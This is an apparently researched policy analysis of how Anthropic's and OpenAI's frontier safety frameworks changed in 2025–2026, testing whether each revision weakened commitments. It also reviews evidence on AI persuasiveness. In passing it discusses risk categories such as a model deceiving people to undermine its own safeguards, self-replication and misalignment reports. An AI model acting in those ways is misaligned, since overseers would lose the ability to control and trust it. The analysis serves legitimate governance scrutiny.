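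RAND's statement is good evidence about SL5, but version 2.2 did not firmly require SL5. For the upper research threshold, it firmly required only ASL-4 security, which GovAI equates with SL4. Anthropic said only that it expected a higher standard might be necessary. RAND's statement would justify deleting that expectation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could not reach SL4 alone.

The incentive argument implies that a strict policy can make a company less honest. Suppose a model seems to reach a threshold and the safeguards would take six months to build. The company can declare the threshold crossed and lose six months, or it can argue that the tests are inconclusive. The second choice is easier to defend when the tests really are hard to interpret.

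Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests can't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

This evidence supports rewriting the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the incentive ever distorted a decision. In the same announcement, Anthropic says it handled uncertainty by applying safeguards as a precaution, and that it did this for ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, so the old rule for uncertain cases seems to have worked. The new policy also keeps some of the incentive, because Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and that label can still oblige it to delay the model or submit to outside review.

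The case that the change was necessary is even weaker. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival endangered the world by going ahead without similar safeguards, the situation central to the collective-action argument. GovAI considers three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. It prefers the third, partly because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to claim that it adds little to the risk others create.

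However, the temptation remains in version 3.0, which also lets Anthropic justify a model by comparing it with its rivals' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if that comparison plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic could have added the same reports and approvals to the old exception and kept the default of stopping. With that narrower change, Anthropic would have been just as open about the pressure from competitors.

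The rewrite also lacks adequate substitutes. The Roadmap covers many of the same risks but isn't binding. The Risk Reports are binding, but they don't require Anthropic to stop. For nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, there is neither a reason nor a replacement, so the rewrite would fail the justified test even if Karnofsky were right about everything else.

### GovAI's view and the charge of broken promises

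GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would pause in practice, and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a commitment it would not follow.

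They also stress that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. This is a fair point, and it explains much of the disagreement about the rewrite. The ASL-3 protections against biological misuse remain, and Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust over time. Nearly all the important losses concern models more dangerous than those of February 2026. Coders will therefore find little harm if they weight only the next few models, but a lot if they weight the whole range of capability. The second weighting suits a framework better, because a framework is written in advance to settle what happens at capabilities that no model has reached.

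Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was much harsher and accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. GovAI reports a similar complaint from people who felt that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was and had not corrected that impression. In his post, which GovAI quotes, Karnofsky says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. "Implied" is an odd word for the ASL-3 rule, in which Anthropic explicitly said it would "pause training". The word better fits the higher thresholds, for which the general promise had no detailed procedure.

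Whether this broke a promise depends partly on what Anthropic had promised about the policy itself. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new text by the date it took effect. But other people could reasonably have relied on its public commitment not to build certain models without safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew that commitment as those models came closer to being built. A non-regression test gives such a commitment full weight even if the company has never had to act on it.

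GovAI also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken their own without adding comparable reports. It was writing within weeks of the rewrite, too early to know whether they would. Meta and xAI would be natural companies to check, but a weaker framework from either would not be enough to show imitation, because a company can loosen its framework for its own reasons. xAI, for example, had already removed cyber thresholds from its draft framework in 2025. Evidence of imitation would have to include a company dropping something Anthropic had dropped first, such as a pause commitment, and preferably making the same argument for doing so.

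### Can a report replace a duty to stop?

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model poses a high risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. Under version 2.2, it would normally have had to stop. Under version 3.0, it must publish the finding and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If it thinks they do, and neither of the situations involving rivals applies, it can continue without breaking its policy.

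The old policy also required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic could not honestly meet this requirement if the risk was still too high, whereas a Risk Report can satisfy the new policy whatever it concludes.

Reporting has advantages. A company that can publish bad news without having to stop has less reason to hide it. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous, and must describe any gap between its safeguards and the industry recommendations. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale autonomous research. These models could cause harm even if they are never released. GovAI says no other frontier company explains its decisions in this structured way.

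Anthropic's later practice suggests that it takes these reports seriously. Its August 2026 Risk Report uses eight main claims to make an argument about misaligned models, and includes a section on limitations and a review by Claude. One claim is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall argument is close to the kind that version 2.2 required, though Anthropic's current policy would let it publish a much less reassuring one.

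The Roadmap seems to have influenced the company's work too. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also met a goal for its internal search for jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. A company can evidently meet non-binding targets, but Anthropic assessed this result itself, and a target date for better testing does not determine which models it may release in the meantime.

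Timing is another weakness. Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish its analysis after determining that an internal model poses significant new risks, and it can keep using the model while it writes. When outside review is required, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment within another 30 days. The reviewers may therefore finish after Anthropic has made its decision.

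A report could replace a duty to stop if someone who read it could refuse approval. Version 3.0 comes closest to this by requiring the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rest largely on comparisons with rivals. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In most cases, Anthropic's rewrite removed the requirement and relies on the company being willing to hold a model back.

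These considerations affect the weights in the aggregate test. The long table above has eleven losses, seven gains and four unclear changes. With equal weights and the unclear changes counted as 0, version 3.0 scores 7 − 11 = −4. The score would be −8 if all four unclear changes were losses and 0 if all were gains. If the Risk Reports have weight *w*, the duty to stop has weight *p*, and every other gain or loss has weight 1, with unclear changes still at 0, the score is (6 + *w*) − (10 + *p*), and the revision passes only if *w* is at least *p* + 4.

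Version 3.0 therefore passes only if a reader values the Risk Reports more than the duty to stop, by a margin of four ordinary obligations. Counting each part of the Risk Reports separately would help the revision, but the duty to stop also has several parts, including interim measures, withdrawal of the model, deletion of its weights and a halt to training. Someone who was certain that Anthropic would never pause might still accept the exchange. But that relies on a prediction about the company's behaviour, and this test compares only the texts, so the duty has to count as written.

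### The four updates since February

Anthropic's AI research threshold could be read as measuring either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. That threshold is harder to reach, because doubling research effort may not double progress. But version 2.2 had also measured the pace of progress, so Anthropic probably never intended the other reading. Whether this change would have failed a non-regression test is best left undecided.

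The same update added a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which Anthropic says was already true. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report, whereas the current text requires internal feedback without saying that the reviewers must be separate. If that edit dates from April, as the changelog suggests, version 3.1 fails the strict test on a small point, and also the justified test, because the changelog gives no reason for the edit. The aggregate result is too close to call, because it depends on how a reader scores the threshold change and whether the statement about pausing counts as a gain.

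Version 3.2, later in April, contains the clearest improvements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of any Risk Report, although the review may be private. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers and must brief it regularly. Version 3.0 had required outside review only if a model was highly capable and the public report was heavily redacted. Anthropic decided whether the model was highly capable, and shared the decision about redaction with the Trust. Judging by the changes Anthropic lists, version 3.2 is the only one of the company's eight revisions that passes every test.

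In May, version 3.3 redrew the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Who receives it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
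| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new threshold covers less harmful weapons but requires more help from the model, so neither threshold covers every case the other does. For example, only the new text clearly covers a model that could stand in for a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. If a model gave significant help with a far deadlier weapon but still needed a specialist for one crucial step, only the old text would cover it. The new threshold has a practical advantage: it suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as other companies release better models.

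Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must analyse a new public model between Risk Reports. The duty used to apply if the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. It now applies only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, including in the separate documents it publishes with new models. For example, if "significantly" means 15 points on some scale, the latest Risk Report covers a model at 100, and Anthropic has since analysed one at 108, then a model at 116 would have triggered the old duty but not the new one. This small loss is enough to fail the strict test. Anthropic said it was refining its approach but published no evidence that the old rule caused problems, so the update also fails the justified test. With equal weights, the update scores −1, or between −2 and 0 depending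 on the weapons threshold, and probably fails the aggregate test.

Version 3.4, from July, revised the AI research threshold again. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

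In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If chips became scarce and growth without AI tools fell to threefold a year, but the tools restored it to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace by fitting two years of threefold growth into one. Overall progress would still be no faster than before. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue.

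The explanation is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. But version 3.0 compared progress with the 2018 to 2024 average, while version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained rate, which cannot be lower than that average if it covers those years. Version 3.4 also adds conditions about the cause of the acceleration and what will follow. The new threshold is therefore harder to reach, at least on the second route.

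Three other changes in version 3.4 weaken the reports:

- Anthropic must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.
- A report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier.
- Different outside reviewers may each see only part of it.

In return, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version, which it says it already did. Even leaving the threshold aside, the update scores 1 − 3 = −2 and fails the aggregate test. It also fails the justified test. Anthropic explained each change clearly, citing sensitive information and the company's growth for the change to staff access, but it published no evidence and offered only a partial substitute.

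### Security at the AI research threshold

Every version since October 2024 has specified, in some form, how well Anthropic must protect a model that automates AI research. The history of this obligation shows how much a commitment can change through a series of edits that each look different.

| Version | Ability that matters | Firm requirement for security | What Anthropic expects or recommends |
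|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Entry-level researcher's job, or dramatic acceleration | ASL-3 | A higher standard |
| 2.1 | Entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 | Nothing higher |
| | Dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-4 | Possibly higher |
| 2.2 | Entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3, without protection from insiders who have access | Nothing higher |
| | Dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-4 | Possibly higher |
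| 3.0 | Two years of progress in one | None at this threshold | Research on stronger security, and about SL4 for the industry |
| 3.4 | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the fastest past pace | None at this threshold | The same |

Requirements for the most capable models were strongest in version 2.1, which first made ASL-4 a firm minimum, and version 2.2, which kept it. For an automated entry-level researcher, version 2.0 had the strongest text because it combined ASL-3 with an expectation of more. Version 3.4 is weaker in both cases. The entire reduction in firm requirements for the most capable models came in February 2026, but the July update made the threshold harder to reach, so even Anthropic's plans for models that reach it may now apply later.

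Those plans include an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats, including from insiders. This could restore some of the protection that Anthropic gave up in May 2025. The right grade for it is a statement of intent, because the fuller version is in the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can change. The policy says that Anthropic "will" achieve it, but according to a footnote, the column with that wording only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

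A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers would almost certainly also be able to help beginners make biological weapons, and Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections for any model with that ability. The model's weights would therefore have security designed mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. Version 2.1 would have required Anthropic to protect the same weights from states.

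## Was OpenAI's removal of persuasion a regression?

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 fails both the strict test and the justified test. The aggregate test applies to the revision as a whole, where this change counts only as a loss. Unlike the cyber risks that Anthropic dropped in 2026, persuasion already had defined thresholds, a set of tests and a published score when OpenAI removed it.

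### What OpenAI promised in 2023

Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human effort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) therefore rates a model by the kind of human persuasion it can match at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
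| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed or a conversation with a random person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

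OpenAI also used this category for its tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over secrets or access.

The rules for High and Critical persuasion risk were the same as for biological weapons. OpenAI would tighten security against theft, and it would not release a High model or further develop a Critical one unless safeguards brought the score down. It suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough to allow the release of a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Independent auditors would check the tests.

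The Medium threshold is fairly easy to test, because researchers can compare a model's persuasiveness with that of an op-ed or a conversation. The High threshold is much vaguer. OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent, which could be a party leader, a famous broadcaster or the organiser of a successful campaign. Such people owe much of their influence to an audience that already trusts them, and a test of individual messages would not measure the effect of that trust.

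### How OpenAI scored its models

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on one of its main models at the time, rates persuasion as borderline Medium risk and the other three categories as Low. OpenAI used the highest category score as the overall score, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

For text, OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases, just enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had registered in advance.

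To test GPT-4o's voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. A week later, both of GPT-4o's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice version Low for persuasion risk.

OpenAI later published framework results for o1 and several other models. If it followed its own release rule, none of these models scored above Medium for persuasion with safeguards in place. The rule therefore mattered mainly for future models.

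### Which of the five criteria does persuasion fail?

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably at Critical, less clearly below |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since OpenAI had already run tests, but not for High |
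| Severe | A plausible way to cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Disputed |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, because of the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly put right | Disputed |

The judgements in the last column are not OpenAI's. The company said only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and did not name the criterion they fail. The remark appears in a sentence about its definition of severe harm, which suggests that it had severity in mind. But Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the only technical ground he could find for the removal was the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm.

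Severity is an odd reason to remove persuasion because OpenAI's definition of severe harm had barely changed. In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people, and it tracked persuasion under that definition. Swaying an election does not by itself meet the 2023 or the 2025 definition. But the 2025 criterion requires only a plausible route to severe harm, and a model that could make almost anyone act against their own interests would create several such routes, such as persuading officials to start a war.

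The other ground has more merit. Voters can change their minds and remove a government at the next election, and in OpenAI's voice tests the persuasive effects had almost vanished within a week. Mowshowitz accepted that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong in the framework, but he objected that people who have been persuaded may not want to reverse the result. A model at the Critical level could also convince its users that it was harmless.

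Persuasion could have stayed in OpenAI's 2025 framework despite failing a criterion. The framework has a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list but left persuasion off.

Two of the research categories include parts of the old persuasion category. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering by a model acting without human direction, and the other includes deception by a model that undermines its own safeguards. Neither covers a person who uses a model to manipulate voters.

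### Where OpenAI sent the risk

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the revision, names three places where the company would now handle persuasion. Judging by OpenAI's descriptions, none of them has a capability threshold, a required pre-release test or a rule blocking release.

The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI says these rules prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds in safeguards to support the ban. In one respect the ban goes further than the 2023 levels, because it applies even to a model that is only moderately persuasive. But it doesn't specify what OpenAI should do if a model is so persuasive that the safeguards are inadequate.

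OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. This restriction applies to customers, so it does not limit which models the company may build or sell. A foreign intelligence service trying to influence an election is also unlikely to comply with it.

Finally, OpenAI investigates misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape public opinion. Its investigators can close accounts and learn how attackers work, but only after someone has started to misuse a model.

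At least two of these three measures predate the April 2025 revision, so they don't count as gains. The revised framework links to a version of the Model Spec and a report on disrupted misuse that both date from February 2025, and OpenAI had already promised in 2023 to monitor misuse. The revision therefore removed persuasion as a tracked category and added at most one of these measures.

The difference matters most for a model that would have scored High or Critical on persuasion. OpenAI can now release or further develop such a model without testing it for persuasion.

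### Is persuasion a problem for society to solve?

OpenAI argued that many of the challenges require solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it was on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital media came from, and that it supported state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

This argument is reasonable but limited. One company cannot control how a message spreads after a customer copies it elsewhere, and voters will encounter content from many developers' models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought terms of service were a sensible way to handle the risk. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

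Other experts were less comfortable. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He thought it was not yet clear how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, worried more generally about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models come close to posing them.

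Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI and that work on Medium-level risks belongs outside the framework. But he thought OpenAI should remain responsible for High and Critical risks. He argued that no public response could cope with a Critical-level model, even if people knew it was coming.

He is right about the Critical level. Labels and media literacy help people who can still weigh a message once they know its source, but OpenAI defined Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone. The company could also have kept testing its models while supporting new laws.

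### Did the 2026 document restore the category?

OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet new legal requirements. The new document covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

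The section on risk tiers has a heading for each of these four risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for every risk except harmful manipulation. For that risk, OpenAI provides only a short paragraph, in which it calls its approach "exploratory" and says the approach may change substantially.

| | 2023 framework | 2026 document |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of capability | Four | None |
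| Tests before release | Required | OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better |
| When OpenAI must withhold a model | If it scores above Medium with safeguards on | If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which OpenAI does not define for manipulation |
| When OpenAI must stop development | If it scores above Critical's lower limit with safeguards on | No stated level |
| Models covered | Models in training as well as released ones | Mainly released models |

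The document restores the name of the risk and some duties to manage it, but not the thresholds. Its general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk covers manipulation, but OpenAI would struggle to apply it in practice. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. Outsiders could not tell from the text how persuasive a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back.

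### How persuasive are current models?

The most thorough evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The study included four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

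The AI systems included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters could choose the topics and research them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
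| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said in their place. In that experiment alone, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

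In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a political campaign.

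These results put current models above OpenAI's example for Medium, which compared a Medium model to a conversation with a random person. The AI systems changed opinions by 12.9 points, almost three times the 4.7 points for random members of the public.

Whether the AI systems reach High depends on what "country-wide change agent" means. If it means someone who argues better than professionals and can do so with millions of people, the systems qualify on skill, and their low cost makes the scale conceivable. If it means someone who durably changes a country's opinion, the study falls well short of showing that they qualify. OpenAI left a wide gap between an ordinary person and a change agent, and the study's expert persuaders fall within that gap. The fairest rating is therefore above the Medium example, with High not ruled out. The evidence does not support Critical, because moving someone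 13 points on a scale or persuading them to give up a few pence is far from making almost anyone act against their interests.

The rating would also differ between developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent top performer, so the averages may overstate how persuasive OpenAI's models are.

### The verdict

The removal clearly fails the strict test. OpenAI can still do everything the old text allowed, and it can now also develop or release a highly persuasive model without testing or limiting its ability to persuade.

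Removing persuasion eliminated at least four obligations: testing for it, protecting a model rated High from theft, withholding that model from release, and stopping development of one rated Critical. In the aggregate test, those four count as −4 if weighted equally. The measures OpenAI named as replacements add little or nothing, because most of them demonstrably existed already. Version 2 would therefore pass only if the rest of the revision made up the difference.

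Under the justified test, only what people could know in April 2025 counts, so the Hackenburg study cannot count against OpenAI. Even without it, the removal fails all three conditions. OpenAI gave a reason but no evidence for it, and did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It could have made a narrower change, such as clarifying High and dropping only the lower levels, which would have stopped a borderline persuasion score from determining a model's overall rating. It could also have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons, although that would still have weakened the framework. None of the substitutes requires OpenAI to hold back a model because it is too persuasive.

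## Did the rest of OpenAI's 2025 rewrite lower protection?

OpenAI's April 2025 revision fails all three tests, even without counting the removal of persuasion. OpenAI dropped or loosened more obligations than it added, and it explained only some of the losses. But the revision also made a large improvement to the safeguards against models acting against OpenAI's wishes. In 2023 OpenAI wrote one sentence about evidence that its models would not do this. The new text requires safeguards against it before OpenAI can use certain models widely inside the company.

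In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the coming changes as "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". The rewrite also changed how OpenAI decides, under the framework, whether a model is safe to release.

### From scores to safeguards

The 2023 text allowed release only if a model scored Medium or below when retested with its safeguards on. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI measures a model's capability without safeguards and compares it with two thresholds, High and Critical. If the model reaches High, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the safeguards and judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive then makes the final decision.

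OpenAI gave a good reason for the change. It called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and Zach Stein-Perlman agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A safeguarded model scores low because it usually refuses direct requests for help with a weapon, but a determined user may still get that help with a jailbreak. However, Stein-Perlman quoted only the first half of OpenAI's 2023 sentence about these tests. In the second half, OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" with safeguards on, which should include known jailbreaks.

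The new method requires better evidence. For each way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI must choose safeguards, a measure of how well each one works, and a level of performance it must reach. But OpenAI sets that level itself, and it doesn't define "sufficiently". As Stein-Perlman pointed out, the phrase would fit any dangerous level of capability. The old limit was easier to check. It allowed a model with safeguards on to help experts make a known biological weapon, but not to enable beginners to do so.

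Suppose a model can help beginners, and one jailbreak attempt in a thousand gets past its safeguards. Read strictly, the 2023 text would forbid its release, because the worst known case is still High. Under the 2025 text, the advisory group could decide that OpenAI would catch the few successful users in time. But the 2023 text allowed the release of a model that scored Medium on the retest without further steps, whereas the 2025 text also requires a report on its safeguards. Each text allows something that the other rules out, so neither release rule is consistently stricter.

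### Where the thresholds can be compared

The thresholds are easier to compare, because the two texts often place the same ability at different levels. Each model in this table is assumed to have only the ability described and any lesser abilities it implies. Where a model moves between High and Critical, the last column covers only its development, because the release rules cannot be compared.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | 2025 level | Protection |
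|---|---|---|---|
| Help an expert develop a weak new biological threat | High | Below High | Falls |
| Help a beginner with basic training make a known biological weapon | High | High | Not comparable |
| Help anyone, trained or not, make a known biological weapon | Critical | High | Falls |
| Help a beginner with basic training make a radiological weapon | High | Research category | Falls |
| Survive and copy itself with minimal instruction | Critical | Research category | Falls |
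| Do AI research alone, as well as an ordinary researcher | Critical | Probably High | Falls |
| Speed up OpenAI's progress fivefold for several months, with humans still doing part of the work | Probably High | Critical | Rises |
| Find and exploit useful flaws in moderately defended systems on its own | Probably Medium | High | Rises |
| Do the same in many well-defended critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical | Rises |

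Both losses for biological weapons come from the new definitions of High and Critical. A model is now High if it makes an existing kind of threat much worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind. A model that lets anyone make a known weapon therefore drops from Critical to High. A model that creates a weak new threat reaches neither level, because High covers only known threats and Critical covers only "highly dangerous" new ones. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to catch weak new threats because it saw them as a "leading indicator" of catastrophic ones. It did not explain in 2025 why it no longer needed that warning.

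OpenAI strengthened the cyber thresholds. To reach Critical in 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The 2025 text keeps the second route and lowers the first to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI used this lower threshold when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. Stein-Perlman still thought the Critical threshold was extremely high. He also worried that High requires a model to automate attacks, because a model could make human attackers far more effective before it can automate attacks itself.

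OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered AI research under "model autonomy", before the 2025 rewrite made AI self-improvement its own tracked category. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed. Now it must either be a "superhuman" research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm such a speed-up, it would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate (3 × 5). Anthropic's comparable threshold at the time required only a doubling of the pace.

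OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also specifies fewer safeguards for self-improvement at the High level. The guidelines list only security against theft, although the general rule still requires sufficient safeguards before release.

The rest of model autonomy became research categories, in which OpenAI must study a risk but need not withhold a model. If a model could survive and copy itself, the 2023 text would have required OpenAI to stop developing it further until safeguards lowered its score. Under the 2025 text, the "potential response" is to make replication a tracked category. OpenAI said the threat models for this risk were not mature enough. Anthropic had dropped its replication threshold six months earlier, so neither company's framework now required full safeguards for this ability alone.

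OpenAI defended the move of nuclear and radiological risks in more detail. It argued that knowledge of how to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. This argument is fair for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones, which can spread ordinary radioactive material without a secret design or a nuclear explosion. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but it no longer has to test for this capability before every release. OpenAI covered both risks again in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but that was too late to count for the April 2025 revision.

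### What happened to testing

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part. That is mostly true of safeguards, since neither level triggered any. But Medium was the highest level at which a model could be released, and a rise from Low to Medium was also a sign that High might be next. Mowshowitz, writing mainly about persuasion, argued that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

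The 2023 scorecard also had a row for "unknown unknowns", dangers that OpenAI had not yet identified. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI removed it, because he thought it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. He is right that the row made no sense, since nobody can score a risk they have not identified. OpenAI's underlying promise to search continually for new categories of risk was more sensible. It now promises instead to review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

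The loss is bigger for tests of fine-tuned models. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The 2025 text still requires testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools. But the tests now depend on how much access users will have, and OpenAI gives releasing a model's weights as an example of when it would fine-tune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this change.

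OpenAI argues in the framework that a test should approximate what a real attacker could get out of the model, so if customers cannot fine-tune it, a fine-tuned version may overstate the danger. This argument is weak when it comes to theft, because someone who steals the weights can train the model however they like. OpenAI uses these tests partly to decide whether the model needs stronger protection from thieves, so by leaving out fine-tuning it would be assuming that its security works before finding out how much security it needs.

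According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had never kept its promise about fine-tuning. That is a serious criticism of OpenAI's practice, but it doesn't excuse the weaker text. He also objected that the new framework treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, without adding a margin for abilities the tests miss.

OpenAI removed the compute-based testing interval. Under the new text, it tests a model before release, and tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If OpenAI underestimates a model, it could therefore skip the development test that would have revealed the error.

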